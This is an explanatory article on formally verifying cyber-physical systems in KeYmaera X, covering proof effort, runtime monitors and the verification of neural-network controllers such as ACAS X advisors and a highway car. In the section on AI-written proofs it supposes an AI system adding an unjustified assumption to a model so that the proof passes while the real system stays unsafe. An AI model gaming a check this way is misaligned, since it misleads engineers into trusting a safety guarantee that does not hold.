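The prover takes many of these steps by itself, so the counts measure the size of a proof, not the hours of human work. The number of symbols in a model is, alone, a poor guide to the length of its proof. The robot's proof is almost 90 times as long as the tank's, although its model has fewer than three times as many symbols, and the train model has the most symbols but the second-shortest proof. The robot is the only one of the five whose equations of motion have no solution that the prover can simply substitute.

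### What a person has to supply

Before starting a proof, someone has to find a model simple enough to verify. For the driving platform Autoware, Ishii first wrote a model close to the real controller, with many sines and cosines, and judged its properties too difficult to prove in KeYmaera X. A second model removes the trigonometry by measuring positions in the car's frame of reference, and lets the controller choose any curvature and acceleration within certain limits. Ishii then needed a separate argument that the simple model covers the detailed one.

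The prover also needs an invariant and, often, hints. Ishii's safety proof had to treat parts of the invariant separately for accelerating and braking, with some algebra by hand in each case. The proof that the car can reach its waypoint needed an extra expression that keeps shrinking as the car approaches.

Hints matter because the arithmetic can be slow. KeYmaera X reduces a model to formulas about real numbers, and a computer can in principle decide any such formula built from addition, multiplication and comparison. But the general procedures take doubly exponential time in the worst case, as Qian and Platzer (2026) point out in *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations*. If the number of steps grows like 2 to the power 2ⱽ, where V is the number of variables, it is 65,536 for four variables and about 4.3 billion for five. A person can sometimes make an impractically slow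 calculation quick by splitting a formula into cases or noticing that one variable doesn't matter.

Most of these procedures also return an answer without a proof that another program could check. KeYmaera X checks every logical step with a small trusted core, but it usually has to trust an outside program for the arithmetic.

Qian and Platzer avoid both problems for certain questions about linear differential equations. They show that dL can reduce these questions to linear arithmetic, which computers can decide efficiently and with checkable proofs. The property being proved must also be linear and have some slack (a strict inequality, for example), and the time span must be finite. Even the train from the braking example falls outside this result. Its equations of motion are linear, but its invariant is nonlinear because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

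### Keeping a proof up to date

The robot model that Ishii adapted already had proofs in KeYmaera X, but they no longer ran in the current version. They relied on several tactics (small programs that carry out a series of proof steps) that recent releases no longer offer. The old proofs were still correct, and Ishii could follow their overall structure, but the properties had to be proved again from scratch. A company that wanted to keep a safety proof for the thirty-year life of a train would have to budget for such rework.

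Changing the model also takes work, even when the change looks trivial. The aircraft system ACAS X has two formulas for the region in which its advice is safe. One refers to the positions of the aircraft at every future moment, which makes it convenient for proofs but slow to evaluate. The other splits the region into cases and needs only quick arithmetic, so an on-board computer can use it. The formulas agree under simple assumptions, such as that certain constants are not negative. But KeYmaera X could automatically swap one formula for another inside a model only if they agreed in every state, so the safety proof had to be transferred by hand, which took more than 200 tactics.

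*Refactoring-as-Propositions* adds rules for swaps that are valid only where they are made. With these rules, the transfer takes 16 tactics. The same rules can turn a model whose controller reacts the instant an event occurs into one whose controller runs on a clock. Engineers can then prove the first model, which is easier, and carry the proof over to the second, which they can build.

These rules apply directly only if the new model adds no behaviour to the old one. Platzer's group added behaviour when it replaced fixed obstacles with moving ones in its ground-robot model, so a change of that kind still needs a new safety argument.

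### How much the computer can take over

Automation has gone furthest for the runtime monitors. Deriving the controller monitor for the speed-limit car in the older prover KeYmaera took 377 steps, 247 of them manual. The prover split the problem into 32 branches that repeated many of the same conditions, and the finished formula contained 2,452 operators. Because an outside program had simplified the formula during the derivation, KeYmaera had to recheck the result, which took another 226,543 steps.

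KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place instead of splitting it up. Generating the same monitor now takes about two seconds and no manual steps, and the monitor now has 163 operators. KeYmaera X uses 7,312 steps to generate it, but its steps are simpler, so the two totals are not comparable.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that this kind of derivation always succeeds if the equations of motion are solvable and the control cycle contains no further loops. For prediction monitors, the bound on the physical deviation must also be constant. KeYmaera X also derived the ground robot's controller monitor automatically, even though the robot's equations are not solvable, because a controller monitor leaves out the motion. In 2016 it could not yet derive prediction monitors, which have to include the motion.

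All of this starts from a model that somebody has already proved safe. Proving the model safe is harder, and KeYmaera X's *Publications* page lists two tools for it, Pegasus (2019) and CESAR (2024). Pegasus combines several methods to search for invariants of differential equations. KeYmaera X then checks the candidates, so an incorrect one wastes time but cannot lead to a false theorem.

CESAR helps complete the controller. An engineer writes down the equations of motion, the possible actions and the safety property, but leaves blank the conditions under which each action is allowed. CESAR looks for conditions that are safe and as permissive as possible. For the tank, the blank would be the upper limit on the flow, which a person had to work out from the delay. With either tool, someone still has to write the equations and the safety property.

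Engineers may also already have a candidate for the invariant, because many design controllers around a control barrier function. This is a quantity that is at least zero wherever the system is safe, and the controller must keep it from falling too fast. The free space in the tank, m − x, would work as such a function. If it never shrinks faster than in proportion to its size, it never drops below zero.

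In *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, Panja and Platzer (2026) note that engineers traditionally use these functions without verifying them, and that rounding errors can undermine the existing numerical checks. Their new proof rules let engineers verify a candidate function in dL, but someone still has to propose the function and a suitable limit on how fast its value may fall.

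### What AI-written proofs would change

Language models are well suited to guessing invariants and repairing broken proofs. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to the kind of system that dL describes, and AI systems already write computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. They are safe to use with a prover like KeYmaera X because its core rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms, whether a person or an AI proposed it.

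If AI becomes as good at dL proofs as it is at pure mathematics, the objection that proofs need experts will be much weaker. An AI system could try hundreds of invariants, work through the case splits and redo a proof overnight when a tactic is no longer available. The arithmetic would still need as much computation in the worst case, though an AI system might find ways to avoid that case, as people do.

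Proofs that need less expert work would still not show that a model is accurate. Checking the model may become more important, because adding an assumption always makes a theorem easier to prove. For example, an AI system that could edit the water tank's model could add the constraint x ≤ m to the plant. The modeled tank could then never overflow, whatever the controller did. KeYmaera X would correctly accept the proof, but the real tank could still overflow.

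### Checking a network for every input

A neural network has far too many parts for anyone to prove it safe in dL by hand. VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues developed for proving networks safe in advance, keeps the network out of that proof. It takes a controller that somebody has already verified in dL, derives its controller monitor with ModelPlex, and turns the monitor into a condition on the network:

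```
state satisfies the invariant  →  network's action passes the controller monitor
```

A runtime monitor checks this condition for one state at a time, while VerSAILLE requires a proof that it holds for every state in the invariant. Other states can be ignored because the system never reaches them as long as the model is accurate. If the condition holds throughout the invariant, the dL guarantee carries over to the network.

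The hard part is checking the condition, because programs that analyse neural networks can usually handle only linear conditions in a standard form, whereas braking distances involve squares and the monitors combine many cases. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which divides the possible inputs into regions, encloses each curved boundary between straight lines, and then runs an existing network checker on each region.

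The straight lines are only approximate, so some of the counterexamples are false alarms. Mosaic identifies these with exact arithmetic, which is feasible because each unit in the networks outputs either zero or its input unchanged. Within a small enough region, each unit stays in one of these two modes, so the whole network reduces to a single linear function, and the exact calculation involves only the network's inputs, not its neurons. In the worst case, the running time still doubles with each additional neuron, but without this reduction it would be doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

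The main test used neural networks that give advice like that of ACAS X, each with 270 neurons in six layers. Teuber and colleagues examined encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. They analyzed eight cases separately, one for each piece of advice the pilot might already be following. When that advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the networks were safe for every input in the range, and each proof took about 20 minutes. In the other six cases they were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one example, the pilot is climbing on the network's advice when the network instead advises a descent, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

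Some of the other counterexamples may be less serious, because the condition comes from the 2015 theorem by Jeannin and colleagues, which ignores possible later corrections. But when the other aircraft was allowed to climb or descend, a partial search also found counterexamples for the two cases that had been safe.

The method was faster in a smaller test on cruise control, where it either proved a network safe or listed all its counterexamples within five minutes. In another smaller test, a network that steered a Zeppelin through changing winds performed very well on average, but the method showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could fail in unlikely gusts.

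The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified have 270 neurons. Other methods can analyse networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they examine only a tiny part of the input space, such as small changes to one particular input. Teuber and colleagues also report a shortage of networks safe enough to pass, which a better checker cannot fix.

### A network that drives on a highway

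The same problem arose in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), where Prebet, Teuber and Platzer took up a public challenge to verify a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. Their dL model has a single lane and two cars. The controlled car reacts within a fixed maximum time and can always brake with at least a certain force. The other car may brake or accelerate freely within physical limits. They proved in KeYmaera X that a car whose controller follows their rules never collides, however long the trip. When the controlled car is behind, the main rule is that it must still be able to stop in time if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible.

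Before they could check a network, they found that the challenge's simulator did not match its written description. The supplied networks could brake only by lowering a target speed in steps. If the car was travelling at 10 and its target was 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15, so the car still sped up.

The researchers trained a new network with a real brake command, and the check returned 14,917 regions of counterexamples. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented every crash in ordinary traffic. Cars rarely braked hard during training, so the network had not learned to allow for hard braking.

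In a second attempt, Prebet and colleagues made emergency stops common in training. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because the computation needed for the check grows exponentially with network size. This network drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash, but the check still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

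A few of these crashes were caused by the simulator. In 221 cases the car crashed even with the brakes fully on, which the dL proof rules out. The simulator used time steps that were too coarse, and those crashes disappeared with finer steps. Almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

The check worked well for finding faults that a thousand test runs had missed, but it did not prove that either network was safe, and the second network had only 32 neurons in those layers.

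### Guarding a network instead of proving it safe

A runtime monitor doesn't have this problem with size. It examines the action that the network proposes, so it needs the same amount of computation for 32 neurons as for 32 billion. Prebet and colleagues tried this on their first network. Behind a car that braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when it drove alone. With a monitor that replaced unsafe actions, it never crashed. A gentler version of the monitor, which chose the safe action that the network ranked highest, also prevented every crash. With either version, the network scored about three times as high on the simulator's measure of good driving as it did alone.

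These zeros depend partly on how the experiment was set up. The simulator's physics differed from the dL model so often that a full model monitor would have rejected the model in most situations, and the gentler version would then have stopped intervening. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the monitor to check only whether the cars were still in a state from which the controller could keep them safe. They also had to widen its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range.

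A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. Prebet and colleagues think proofs about the network itself are useful when there is no obvious fallback, or when designers want to run the network without a monitor. So far, such proofs are limited to small networks.

Neither approach covers perception. The highway network and the monitor both receive the cars' positions and speeds as numbers, but a real car has to work these out from camera images and other sensor data. If its vision system misses a stationary lorry, the monitor receives data for an empty road and lets the car accelerate. VerSAILLE cannot solve this by checking the vision network too, because nobody has a formula for which patterns of pixels show a lorry. Even with such a formula, the computation needed for Mosaic's exact arithmetic is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the number of inputs, and a camera image has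 thousands of them.

General-purpose models such as chatbots are even harder to verify this way. If a language model steers a robot, a monitor can still check each movement command, because the robot's motion follows equations that engineers can write down and test. But these models mostly produce text, computer code or advice. No such equations describe what a reader will do with a piece of advice, so engineers have nothing from which to derive an invariant or a monitor.
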